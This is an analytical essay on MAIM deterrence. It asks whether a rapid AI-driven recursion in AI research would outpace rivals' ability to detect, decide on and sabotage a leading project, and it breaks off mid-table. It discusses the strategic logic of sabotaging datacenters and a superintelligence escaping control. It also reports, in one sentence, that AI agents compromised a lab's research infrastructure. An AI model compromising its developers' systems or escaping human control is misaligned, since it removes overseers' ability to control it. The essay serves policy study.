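# Does fast intelligence recursion leave too little time for MAIM deterrence?

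## What MAIM proposes and how much time it needs

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed form of deterrence in which states refrain from trying to dominate others through artificial intelligence because they expect rivals to sabotage the project. Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) set out the idea in March 2025 in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They want to deter a race to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

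One of several objections critics have raised to MAIM is about speed. AI systems may eventually do AI research without human researchers, and a project that reached that point might pull ahead so quickly that rival governments could not find out what was happening, decide how to respond and stop it in time. The threat of sabotage would then not deter the state behind the project, because it would expect to finish first.

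### Why rivals would interfere

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that one state's superintelligence endangers the others whether or not that state keeps control of it. A state that keeps control may gain a decisive advantage, which Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, describe as a position so strong that even nuclear-armed adversaries could not significantly resist. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, attribute this advantage less to any single new weapon than to how fast the leading state could invent and field new ones. They also doubt that Russia, for instance, would be reassured by an American promise to use the system peacefully.

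If the state loses control, its rivals and allies face the same runaway system that it does. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes both outcomes in international relations terms. A state with a decisive advantage could turn the present anarchy among states into a hierarchy, and a superintelligence that escaped human control might itself sit at the top. A rival government therefore has a motive to interfere before it knows which outcome is more likely.

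The controlled case is the more disputed of the two. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the MAIM literature, Delaney also expects an early superintelligence to struggle to disable these forces. States can isolate their nuclear command systems from outside networks, and an attempt to disable a whole arsenal would probably leave some warheads usable, possibly dozens. If that is right, a state could have superintelligence for some time before it had a decisive advantage, and its rivals would have longer to act. They would not gain the same time to prevent a loss of control, which could happen well before anyone had found a way to neutralize nuclear weapons.

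### The escalation ladder and the claim that MAIM already exists

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang use the term "maiming attack" for any act that disrupts a rival's AI project. They arrange the possible responses in an escalation ladder, from the least to the most hostile:

1. In espionage, a state's intelligence services find out what a rival project is doing and how far it has come.
2. In covert sabotage, the state degrades the project while hiding its own part in the damage.
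3. In an overt cyberattack, it disrupts the project openly and accepts that the rival will notice.
4. In a kinetic attack, it strikes datacenters physically, a step that the three authors think is probably unnecessary.
5. In broader hostilities, it threatens things that have nothing to do with AI, or climbs the ladders that states already have for other conflicts.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, published David Abecassis's *Refining MAIM* in 2025. *Refining MAIM* gives two reasons for escalating step by step. The other side gets a chance to back down, and the attacker finds out whether milder measures are enough before using harsher ones. Both benefits take time, because the attacker has to see the effect of one step before taking the next.

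*Superintelligence Strategy* also argues that MAIM is already the default condition among AI powers, whether or not any government has adopted it as policy, because states have the motive and the means to cripple each other's projects. Hendrycks and Khoja say these projects are vulnerable because frontier AI needs hardware worth billions of dollars, in datacenters so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground. They add that security at most laboratories is lax and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer could try to fix these weaknesses, but doing so would slow it down in the AI race.

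Wildeford and Delaney complained that the proposal doesn't clearly separate its forecast from its recommendation. Delaney's later review separates them and estimates the forecast's probability for the case in which the United States leads and China is the rival. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone has superintelligence. Given that, he gives a 60% chance that China's attacks would delay American development by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. The product is about 25%. The figures are one analyst's impressions, and he treats the three steps as largely independent, but they show how far the claim that MAIM is the default depends on what governments believe and dare to do. MIRI asks why, if MAIM is the default, nobody has seen threats or sabotage against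 AI progress, apart from export controls. Perhaps no project has yet looked dangerous enough. The weaknesses that Hendrycks and Khoja list are good evidence that a rival could hurt an AI project today, but they don't show whether it would do so soon enough in a crisis.

### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares to attack because the other could still destroy it in return. Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make MAD work. A nuclear attack is an unmistakable red line, the victim can see it coming in time to react, and the victim knows who launched it. The victim's own weapons will very probably survive and reach their targets. Nuclear weapons are hard to lose control of, and both sides understand the arrangement. Wildeford and Delaney judge that MAIM lacks four of these features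 (the clear line, the visibility, the attribution and the shared understanding) and that the other three are in doubt.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this is the wrong standard, because MAD relies on retaliation while MAIM relies on preemption. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. Arnold (2025), a critic of MAIM, had made much the same distinction a month earlier in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*. The reply seems right about attribution, since a government that fears sabotage of its AI project has reason to hold back even if it could never prove who was responsible. MAIM also doesn't need a force that can survive a first strike and hit back.

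But the reply makes timing matter more. MAD does not strictly require anyone to act before a nuclear attack, because a missile submarine that survives can retaliate an hour or a week later, and the attacker has to take that into account either way. A maiming attack, however, has to come before the rival project produces what everyone fears. Once a state holds a decisive advantage, the others by definition can no longer resist it effectively, so a threat they have not carried out by then is useless.

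A state deters by denial when it threatens to make an unwanted act fail, and by punishment when it threatens harm beyond that failure. MIRI classes attacks on the AI project itself as denial, and notes that the escalation ladder crosses into punishment when it reaches broader hostilities. Denial has to happen before the project succeeds. Punishment can often come later, as when a state imposes sanctions years after an invasion, but a state whose AI project had succeeded would be beyond its rivals' reach. The top of the ladder therefore has the same deadline as the steps below it.

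The two regimes also have different goals. Hendrycks and Khoja credit MAD with helping to prevent nuclear war over many decades. They want MAIM only to hold off destabilizing projects for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify. This aim is more modest, but any state could attempt a breakthrough at any point in those years, and its rivals would have to respond quickly enough each time.

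### Intelligence recursion

An intelligence recursion, or recursion for short, is the development most likely to test MAIM deterrence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang use the term for fully autonomous AI research and development, in which many AIs design the next generation of AI without human researchers. At present, AI helps human researchers, who still choose the problems and judge the results.

Their illustration starts with a single AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times the pace of a human. Its owner makes 10,000 copies, which together supply as much raw labor as a million human researchers working day and night. They assume that this speeds up overall progress only tenfold, which would still fit a decade of AI progress into a year. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has talked of doing a decade's worth of research in a year or even a month. Doing it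 in a month would require a speedup of 120 times.

A recursion could turn a small lead into a large one. In early 2025 Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States, and took this as a reason to doubt that either country would get far ahead. A six-month lead stays the same while both countries progress at the same pace. But if the leader begins a recursion with a steady tenfold speedup, and the follower needs six months to reach the same starting point, the leader makes five years' worth of progress in that time. The follower can then begin its own recursion, but it starts five years behind, measured at the old pace. It is disputed whether a real recursion would sustain such a rate, and whether it would last for months or only weeks.

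This is why defenders of MAIM regard a recursion as a bid for dominance and offer it as an example of a red line, a threshold that a state says or implies will provoke a response. Hendrycks and Khoja write that a state that ran one could "leap forward" to superintelligence, perhaps only shortly after its AIs began research at machine speed. Critics use the same reasoning to object that the follower has to notice, decide and act within the six months in which the leader gains five years. If the recursion is faster, it is more frightening, but the follower also has less time to stop it.

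Delaney writes that China may be taken by surprise if AI capabilities rise too fast, but if they rise too slowly, the United States may never gain a decisive advantage and China would have no need to attack. MAIM is most plausible between these extremes, where a recursion could give the United States that advantage but China still has time to stop it.

### The timing condition

The objection comes down to a comparison of two periods. Breakout time is the time from crossing a red line to holding a decisive advantage. Response time is the time a rival needs to detect the crossing, decide what to do and disable the project. Preventive sabotage can work only if

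*detection time + decision time + disabling time < breakout time*

Detection ends when the people who can order a response know enough to act, which may be long after an analyst first becomes suspicious. Disabling ends when the project has stopped. Because the three periods add up, a rival can fail without being very slow at any of them. In an invented case with a breakout time of six months, a rival that needs four months for detection, one for the decision and two for disabling responds a month late, although each step alone would have fitted. Being able to shut down a datacenter within hours would cut this rival's total to just over five months, which is soon enough, but it would not help a rival that needed seven months to discover the recursion.

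Both periods start at the red line, so a state that draws its line at an earlier stage of development gives itself a longer breakout time without slowing anyone's research. For a rival that mainly fears a loss of control, the deadline may come before the breakout time ends, at the point when the developers can no longer correct or switch off what they have built.

In May 2025, Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI compared four possible responses to advanced AI in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They favor an internationally coordinated halt. In another of the four, "Threat of Sabotage", states hold AI capabilities down by threatening each other's projects, and they name MAIM as a version of it. They write that the key challenge for this approach is that states must detect and respond to dangerous AI development faster than any single country's breakout time, which they define as "the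 time needed to secretly advance beyond permitted levels of AI capabilities".

That definition is narrower than the one above in two ways. It assumes that there are permitted levels, whether by treaty or by tacit understanding, and that the offender is hiding its progress. It also sets an earlier deadline, the point at which the project passes the permitted level. A rival that meets Barnett and Scher's condition catches the project before the forbidden capability exists, but one that misses it may still have time, depending on how far the permitted level is from a decisive advantage.

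Barnett and Scher say stability depends on how well states can see into each other's projects, how well they can sabotage them, and how long a breakout takes. They think visibility is probably high now because training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips. It could fall if a dangerous capability needed only a little further training of an existing model, which other states would find very hard to notice in advance. They worry more about breakout times. Once AIs can automate AI research, a breakout may be very short even for a state with limited computing power, so limits on chips alone might no longer give other states much time to respond.

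Barnett and Scher write that states could agree to more monitoring, as they did under the Treaty on Open Skies, which let them fly reconnaissance missions over each other's territory. States could also lengthen breakout times by giving up some of their AI infrastructure, much as the naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington treaty of 1922. Barnett and Scher say they do not know whether such a regime is likely or how stable it would be.

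Deterrence depends as much on what the racing state believes about the timing as on the timing itself. If that state thinks its rivals will be too slow, the threat will not deter it, even if that belief is wrong. Arnold argues that a rival government that suspects a breakthrough and doubts it will get a clearer warning may attack on weak evidence, because it could lose everything by waiting. A breakout time that is too short, or merely looks too short, can therefore lead to a premature attack as well as to an unopposed bid for dominance.

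Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation criticized the MAIM proposal within weeks of its publication in March 2025. Wildeford and Delaney compared it with nuclear deterrence on April 2, and on April 11 Abecassis, writing for MIRI, suggested that a recursion could move too fast for any response. Barnett and Scher followed in May, and Arnold addressed the problem of observation in August. Hendrycks and Khoja replied to the critics in September, and Delaney published his review on December 9.

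## How long a recursion might last

Soon after the MAIM proposal appeared, Dan Hendrycks wrote on X that a recursion "would likely take months and be discernible and disruptable through sabotage". David Abecassis quoted this in his April 2025 essay for MIRI and objected that others think a recursion could plausibly go too fast for a rival to identify it and respond. In September, Hendrycks and Khoja took him to mean "days to weeks" and answered that most projections give a recursion months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals "plenty of time to disrupt".

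Abecassis's April essay doesn't estimate how long a recursion would last. He thinks that very little separates a use of AI that everyone accepts, such as autonomous software development, from a decisive advantage, such as a cyberweapon that can disable a nuclear arsenal. He writes that a rival that waits until a developer deploys AIs capable of a recursion is reacting as late as possible. So even if Hendrycks and Khoja are right about the projections, they won't have answered him if a few months is too short for a government to act.

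### Speed and distance

How long a recursion lasts depends on how much research separates the AIs that start it from superintelligence, and how much faster than today that research goes. Suppose, for illustration, that the gap is five years of research at today's pace, or 260 weeks. A constant speedup of 10 would close it in 26 weeks, a speedup of 50 in about five weeks, and a speedup of 260 in one week. For the recursion to finish in about a month, research would therefore have to run about fifty times faster than today from the first day.

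The distance matters just as much as the speedup, though it gets less attention. If superintelligence is a hundred years away at today's pace, the same speedups give very different results:

| Constant speedup | Five years of progress | A hundred years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26 weeks | 10 years |
| 50 | 5 weeks | 2 years |
| 260 | 1 week | 20 weeks |

A hundred years is not an extreme assumption. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, estimates how long human researchers would need to reach superintelligence without help from AI and with a fixed supply of computing power. It starts from an AI that is better at coding than the best engineers. Its median estimates are 4 years to get from there to an AI that matches the best AI researchers, another 19 to one that is vastly better than those researchers, and 95 more to superintelligence,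 which add up to 118 years.

Kokotajlo and Lifland nevertheless expect the whole stretch to take about one year, because the AIs do more of the research as they improve. They estimate that software progress will be 5 times faster when the superhuman coder arrives, 25 times faster when AIs match the best researchers, 250 times faster at the next milestone and 2,000 times faster at superintelligence. In their forecast, the AIs reach a speedup of 260 only after covering much of the distance, and they still have decades' worth of human research left to do, so the recursion takes longer than the one week that such a speedup might suggest.

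### What the forecasts give

Forecasters measure between different start and end points, so their figures are not directly comparable. Kokotajlo and Lifland's year begins while AI agents carry out the experiments but human scientists still decide what to investigate. A recursion, which by definition runs without human researchers, begins later, when AIs can do the whole job of the best human researcher. If the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, as they assume, their median dates are July 2027 for that stage and April 2028 for superintelligence, which leaves about nine months for the recursion. In the version of *AI 2027* in which the developers race ahead, the recursion takes four months, from August to December 2027.

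The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives a slower median than the group's earlier *AI 2027*. It measures time from the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI that could replace a developer's entire coding staff. With Lifland's settings, the model gives a 26% chance of superintelligence within a year of that point and a 43% chance within three years. Lifland's own estimates are higher, at 30% and 60%, mostly because the model leaves out how AI might speed up chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

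Scott Alexander gives a much longer estimate in *My AI Opinions*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, but he measures the time to a more capable AI, one that could advance technology by a century in one year if it had its own laboratories and factories.

| Forecast | Start | End | Median | Spread | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Superintelligence | About 1 year | 80% interval from 3 months to over 70 years | No growth in computing power for training |
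| AI Futures Project, Lifland's view, December 2025 | Automated coder | Superintelligence | Between 1 and 3 years | 30% under 1 year, 40% over 3 years | Computing power grows, and AIs get better at choosing experiments |
| Astral Codex Ten | Human-level AI | A century of technology in a year | 10 years | 25% under 2 years, 25% over 50 years | The AI controls laboratories and factories |

The funder Open Philanthropy published a framework for estimating AI "takeoff speeds", but it mostly covers the run-up to a recursion, because it focuses on the period before AI can do all the cognitive tasks that humans can. The philosopher Toby Ord uses the term "recursive self-improvement" broadly enough to include cases in which AI research only speeds up by some multiple, or in which the gains quickly fizzle out. A state could therefore cross the red line, with AIs doing all its research, and still be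 far from superintelligence years later.

None of the three forecasts in the table has a median of days or weeks, so Hendrycks and Khoja seem to be right on this point. But the forecasts are weaker support than the phrase "most projections" suggests. Lifland helped produce two of them, and he and Kokotajlo warn that their 2025 forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment. The forecasts also have very wide ranges. Kokotajlo and Lifland give about a one-in-ten chance that superintelligence follows the superhuman coder within three months, and the period without human researchers would be even shorter.

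The short end of the range matters more for deterrence than the median. A developer can measure how quickly its own AIs are improving, while its rivals have to guess. The state behind a fast project will therefore probably know it is fast before anyone else does, and will then have the most reason to think it can finish before a rival stops it.

### What could slow a recursion down

The main argument against a recursion of a few weeks is that AI research needs experiments, and experiments need computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that superhuman coders would write code about 100 times faster than a developer's human staff. They expect overall research to go only about five times faster, because someone still has to wait for experiments to run, interpret the results and decide what to try next. They picture a typical month in which one big training run takes up most of the computing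 power, and the research teams share the rest, testing ideas in very small runs before larger ones. A million extra researchers would still have to wait for the same chips to test their many ideas.

AIs could partly get around this by choosing better experiments. The AI Futures Project calls this skill "research taste" and treats it as the main driver of progress once AIs have taken over the research. As their taste improves, the AIs learn more from each experiment, but the easy discoveries also run out. Whether the recursion accelerates depends on which effect is stronger.

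The modelers express this as a ratio, *b*, which compares the time that each doubling of research speed takes with the time that the previous doubling took. If the first doubling takes a time *T*, then *n* doublings take

*T* × (1 − *b*ⁿ) / (1 − *b*)

Suppose the first doubling takes three months. With *b* = 0.7, roughly the value in the *AI 2027* forecast, ten doublings take just under ten months and make research about a thousand times faster. With *b* = 1.2, the same ten doublings take six and a half years. The newer model's median case is *b* = 1.2 if better taste is the only thing that speeds up research. Each doubling is faster than the last in 38% of its simulations, and in 17% the doublings speed up at least as sharply as in *AI 2027*. Growth in computing power and further automation of coding would make progress faster than these ratios imply, so six and a half years is not a forecast.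 Still, people who agree about the first few months of a recursion can disagree by years about when it ends.

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought estimate whether improvements in software alone could keep accelerating, mainly from trends in how much less computing power AIs need for the same performance. The AI Futures Project thinks it is better to measure research taste. Neither approach can use data from an actual recursion, and Kokotajlo expects that, for now, disputes about how to model one will matter more than new evidence about the models' settings.

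In mid-2026 the AI Futures Project added another source of delay to its model. A better algorithm makes an AI more capable only after someone has trained the AI with it, so the forecasters now simulate the leading project's training runs explicitly. This lowers the chance of a very fast takeoff. One forecaster also allows a 25% chance that unknown bottlenecks make the step from the automated coder to AI at the level of top human experts take more than six months, even if the model predicts less.

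Some of the new evidence suggests that a recursion could be shorter. Early results from P-Zero Research suggest that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 already matches expert humans in research taste on tasks with checkable answers, and Lifland has raised his estimate of how quickly this skill improves. In 2025 he also argued that a project with abundant AI labor could shift to research that needs fewer experiments. This seems plausible, because today's researchers chose their methods when labor was scarce, but nobody knows how much useful research of that kind exists.

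The 2026 forecasts also assume that development goes as fast as technically possible. A government that paused to check whether its AIs were still under control would take longer, and so would one whose rivals were already sabotaging the project.

### From superintelligence to a decisive advantage

All of this concerns the time to superintelligence, but breakout time ends only when a state has a decisive advantage. Even with superintelligence, a state needs time to build and test most weapons, and its armed forces need more time to learn to use them. Kokotajlo and Lifland concentrate on software because developers can use a better algorithm almost at once, while a better chip design takes a long time to produce in quantity. Interceptors and drones presumably take a long time to produce in quantity too. Even the AI at Scott Alexander's end point needs a year, and a good supply of laboratories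 and factories, to deliver a century of technological progress.

Nuclear forces could make this second step longer, since even a superintelligence might not disable them all. Delaney distinguishes a decisive advantage from an "overwhelming" one. A state with a decisive advantage is almost certain to achieve its aims against any adversary, but it might suffer great harm in the process, for instance if a few surviving warheads reached its cities. An overwhelming advantage would let it achieve those aims with almost no harm to itself. A leader with only a decisive advantage might therefore choose not to use it, but rivals could hardly count on that and would still want to act beforehand.

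Michael Mazarr, one of the RAND critics of MAIM, argued in 2026 that the transition to advanced AI will be gradual and uneven. If he is right, the leader might gain an advantage in cyber operations long before it gained one in missile defense, and there might be no single month in which its rivals became helpless. The rivals would have longer to respond, but they would find it harder to decide which step was worth fighting over.

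The case for a long second step is weakest if the leader needs only software. Abecassis's example of a decisive capability is a cyberweapon, which needs no factory. Delaney doubts that a cyberattack could disable well-isolated nuclear forces, but still thinks a leader with a large enough lead could interfere with its rivals' AI development, then build up an economic, industrial and eventually military advantage while they are held back. Superintelligent AI would presumably also help the leader find intruders in its own networks. Rivals may have months or years to act after superintelligence arrives, but sabotage is likely to be harder then than before.

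### The size of the lead

The threat a recursion poses to a rival also depends on how far behind the rival is. A defender of MAIM, commenting under Wildeford and Delaney's article, pointed out that states have to fear the gap in capability between their own AI and a rival's, which acceleration can widen even when the gap in time is small. The commenter also said that stealing the leader's model is arguably a maiming attack because it narrows the gap, even though it damages nothing.

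In mid-2026 the AI Futures Project cited an analysis that put China about seven months behind the United States on an index that combines many benchmarks. This is close to the six months that Wildeford and Delaney estimated in early 2025. Comparisons of public models can understate the lead, because developers use new models internally before releasing them. Anthropic, for instance, deployed its Mythos Preview internally on February 24, 2026, six weeks before announcing it.

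The consequences of a seven-month lead depend on how long the recursion lasts. If it takes nine months, as Kokotajlo and Lifland's median dates imply, the follower starts its own recursion two months before the leader finishes. In the 26-week illustration, the leader finishes about a month before the follower starts. If both projects move at the same speed, the leader has superintelligence to itself for seven months in either case, and it would have to gain a decisive advantage or cripple the follower's project in that time. But after the shorter recursion, the follower starts those seven months with much weaker AI to defend itself.

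China's recursion would probably be slower than the leader's. The AI Futures Project thinks 12% is still a reasonable estimate of China's share of the world's AI computing power, though it says it is unsure of the true figure. If experiments are the bottleneck, a country with fewer chips will have a slower recursion, so one that takes the leader seven months could take China much longer. Delaney similarly argues that even if China stole the United States' models, it might not have enough computing power to compete.

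These numbers make somewhat more concrete Delaney's trade-off, in which a very fast takeoff blindsides China and a very slow one never gives the United States a decisive advantage. He places the middle ground at "months to years", the same range that Hendrycks and Khoja attribute to most projections. He thinks China would then probably have time to notice and respond. A sudden algorithmic breakthrough could still catch China off guard, but he would find that surprising after years of fairly steady progress. In a very slow takeoff, China might expect to catch up through its own work or by stealing models, and so see no need to attack.

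The trade-off is persuasive, but "months to years" is a wide range. It includes both the four-month recursion in *AI 2027* and a three-year one, and a government that could easily stop a three-year recursion might be unable to stop a four-month one. Delaney's argument also assumes that takeoff has a single speed, but the recursion could be short and the step from there to a decisive advantage long. China might then miss the recursion and still have a year before American weapons were ready, though it would be trying to sabotage a country that already had superintelligence to defend it.

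## Whether rivals could detect, decide and act in time

No government has had to respond to a recursion, so estimates of response time rest on comparisons with other crises and on what outsiders can see of AI development today. Critics of MAIM expect delays in detecting the recursion, deciding what to do and disabling the project.

### Detecting a recursion

Arnold thinks governments may watch the wrong things. The MAIM proposal emphasizes chips, computing power and datacenters, but progress also comes from new algorithms, new model architectures and more efficient use of data, which leave fewer outward signs. An intelligence service that relied on counting chips might raise a false alarm if China stockpiled them for a national cloud service, or it might miss a powerful new architecture.

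Arnold's main example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released its R1 model in January 2025 after spending far less than American developers spent on comparable models. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication that Arnold quotes, inferred that American intelligence agencies had not warned them.

DeepSeek surprised Washington by catching up cheaply, but this example is weaker than it looks because a recursion also needs the computing power to run thousands of AI researchers and test their ideas. A small laboratory might make the crucial discovery, but it would struggle to exploit it without large datacenters, which rivals can find.

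It is harder to tell what a datacenter is doing. A commenter on *On the rationality of deterring ASI*, Hendrycks's LessWrong post announcing the MAIM paper, objected that outsiders could hardly tell whether a cluster of chips was still catching up with ChatGPT or already making discoveries far beyond human researchers. A reader of Zvi Mowshowitz's *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* added that some major advances have come from fine-tuning models to reason, which is much less conspicuous than the first, most expensive stage of training. A rival probably needs a source inside the project to know that AIs have taken over the research.

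It may well have one, given the lax security at most laboratories. Hendrycks and Khoja add that intelligence services spy on rivals' technology even when little is at stake. Arnold agrees that the lax security helps China. He thinks the United States would find it much harder to infiltrate Chinese laboratories, which have close ties to their government, although many publish their models. Washington would therefore probably take longer than Beijing to detect a rival's recursion.

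Spying also has limits that matter more when time is short. At least a dozen American laboratories develop frontier models, some at several sites, and a state that is racing ahead has good reason to spread false reports that it is behind. Arnold also notes that spying to monitor a rival is hard to distinguish from spying to steal its work. An operation meant to speed up detection could therefore start a crisis itself.

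He also expects progress to come in spurts, so a laboratory might make a breakthrough and use it before rivals clearly understood what was happening. His extreme case is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "fast takeoff", which lasts minutes, hours or days. Few forecasters expect anything so quick, but a spurt of several weeks would still leave rivals too little time if a spy's report took as long to reach and convince the head of government.

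### Salami slicing

Even a well-placed spy might not know when to raise the alarm. Wildeford and Delaney worry about "salami slicing", in which a state advances in steps so small that none of them clearly crosses the red line, as does Abecassis, writing for MIRI. Abecassis expects AI's usefulness to researchers to grow smoothly. A developer that trains a better programming model also gets a better AI researcher, even if that wasn't the goal, and can't predict how good it will be. The model may improve further after training as people find better ways to use it.

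Delaney gives the defenders' reply that a vague line can still deter. NATO has no precise rule for when it would shoot down a Russian aircraft, but Russia would probably send more of them if it knew that nothing would happen. This is a fair point about deterrence in general, but it helps less with timing. NATO can see an aircraft enter its airspace within minutes, and then only has to decide how seriously to take it. With a recursion, the rival may be unsure both where the line is and whether anyone has crossed it.

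Gradual progress also helps the rival, a point the critics mention less often. If full automation comes after years of partial automation, it can't be a complete surprise. A government that has followed the trend can recruit sources and prepare options early, and then needs only to confirm the final step to full automation.

### The warning signs in 2026

OpenAI has made part of this trend public. Its *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Until June 2026, OpenAI's agents worked fewer hours in total than its research staff, but by mid-August they were doing 3.1 workdays for every human workday.

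The company's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Results varied widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that the agents succeeded at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of the complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models.

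These figures give a rival government a very clear warning that full automation may be coming, but they also show how hard it would be to predict when. OpenAI's staff still set the research priorities, and high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what the agents write. In the six months before the September report, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. All of these measures could keep improving without revealing the week in which human researchers stopped being necessary, and an analyst who proposed a red line at 90% of tasks would have to justify choosing it over 80%.

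The figures also come late. The September report described mid-August, about three weeks earlier. That delay hardly matters while full automation is more than a year away, but in a five-week breakout, a report on the first day would arrive with more than half the time gone. OpenAI publishes these figures voluntarily, though it thinks companies should be required to, and a secret government project would presumably publish nothing.

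Public models are also becoming a poorer guide to what the leading companies have built. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, 2026) reported that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If they do, rivals could not judge the leader by testing its public models. But Axios learned this from inside the companies, which suggests that they have trouble keeping even sensitive matters secret. A rival will probably know that a recursion is near, but whether it will know within weeks that one has started is much less certain.

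### Deciding whether to attack

Leaders would have to decide on this uncertain evidence whether to wait or attack at once. Arnold worries that fear of being dominated will push them to attack, but if the alarm is false, they will have invited retaliation for nothing.

A simple calculation shows why speed makes this worse. Let *p* be the probability that the rival project is about to succeed, *D* the harm of being dominated and *C* the harm that an attack would bring through retaliation and escalation. If the attack is sure to work and waiting would forfeit the last chance to stop the project, attacking looks better when

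*p* × *D* > *C*

A government that considers domination ten times as bad as the conflict would attack once *p* rose above 10%. At that threshold, about nine in ten attacks would hit projects that were not about to succeed. If the attack has only a 50% chance of working, the threshold rises to 20%. In a long breakout, the government could gather evidence for another month and still have time to attack. A short breakout removes that option, which makes mistaken attacks more likely.

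Real governments may hesitate much more than this. Mowshowitz notes that states have rarely launched preventive strikes even when they had good strategic reasons, and that North Korea built nuclear weapons because it correctly bet that nobody would go far enough to stop it. He expects leaders to be strongly tempted to pretend that nothing much is happening.

The risk of nuclear war gives Chinese leaders further reason to hesitate. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Delaney adds that if China fired long-range missiles at the United States, it seems Washington would have no way to know they were non-nuclear. Chinese leaders would want to be very sure before ordering an attack, and becoming sure takes time.

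Arnold also fears a spiral towards striking first, in which each state expects to be attacked if it seems close to superintelligence and so decides to attack before its rival does. The RAND critics similarly warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". A nuclear first strike protects the attacker by destroying the other side's missiles. Sabotaging an AI project does not give this protection because, as a defender of MAIM pointed out in the comments under Wildeford and Delaney's article, the victim can still sabotage the attacker's project. A state may still want to strike early at a project it fears, but going first does little to protect its own project.

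Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs could lead to early or mistaken attacks. They reply that any race to superintelligence creates these dangers, and that MAIM reduces them through agreed escalation ladders and continuing talks about red lines. They are probably right about the source, since two frightened rivals with poor intelligence about each other would exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM. But if a rival learns of the recursion too late, its threat fails regardless of what caused the delay.

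The ladders are a better but partial answer. Leaders who have settled in advance which evidence justifies which response can decide faster, but climbing the ladder still takes time. If a state needs two weeks to see whether each step has worked, three steps take six weeks, which fits within a 26-week breakout but not a five-week one. In a fast recursion, the rival would have to skip the milder steps, which give the other side a chance to back down.

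### What sabotage can achieve

Abecassis doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a project. Developers watch their training runs closely and can return to an earlier version if something goes wrong. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear program, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the projects but didn't stop them. He admits this is a small sample.

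Mowshowitz is not confident that sabotage would delay a project by even a few months, and does not see what a delay of that length would achieve. He also expects sabotage by insiders to get harder as AIs do more of the work and check it for errors. On LessWrong, a commenter on Hendrycks's announcement argued that cyberattacks could disable datacenters for days to weeks at most. Another replied that a state facing permanent defeat would not restrict itself to cyberattacks. The first commenter answered that they objected only to using cyberattacks as the central example.

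Two disruptions at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 give some idea of what an attack might do. On July 20, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. A security incident can evidently halt important work, at least at a company willing to stop. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model, and the computing power allocated to models of that class fell by 59% in the following week. But researchers moved other models onto the freed chips, which made up for about 85% of the drop. A project under attack would presumably look for substitutes just as quickly.

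Defenders of MAIM reply that a project can't easily replace its large datacenters, and Delaney expects that China might catch up while the United States was protecting its datacenters. Mazarr objects in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. An attacker might need to hit only the targets that one project uses, but the government behind that project could give it other companies' chips.

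Defenses against hacking may improve much faster than defenses against missiles, because a recursion supplies plenty of skilled AI labor to find and fix software weaknesses. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that better monitoring could make covert sabotage increasingly infeasible. If projects also became very resistant to cyberattacks, deterrence would depend on threats of missile strikes, which the paper describes as dangerously unstable. The rival would then be left with missile strikes, the option its leaders would take longest to approve.

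Mazarr also argues that a state that reaches superintelligence before its rivals attack could block the attack. Rivals would then have to act before superintelligence arrives, rather than before it gives the state a decisive advantage. Blocking a cyberattack this way is plausible, but stopping missiles would also require building interceptors. The argument also fits poorly with the gradual, uneven transition Mazarr expects, and is strongest if the transition is sudden, which he considers unlikely.

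### Adding up the response

Suppose one rival needs six weeks to detect a recursion, four to decide and four to disable the project, while a better-prepared rival needs one week for each step. These figures are invented. The breakout times come from the earlier illustration of research sped up 10 or 50 times.

| Response | Detect | Decide | Disable | Total | 26-week breakout | 5-week breakout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
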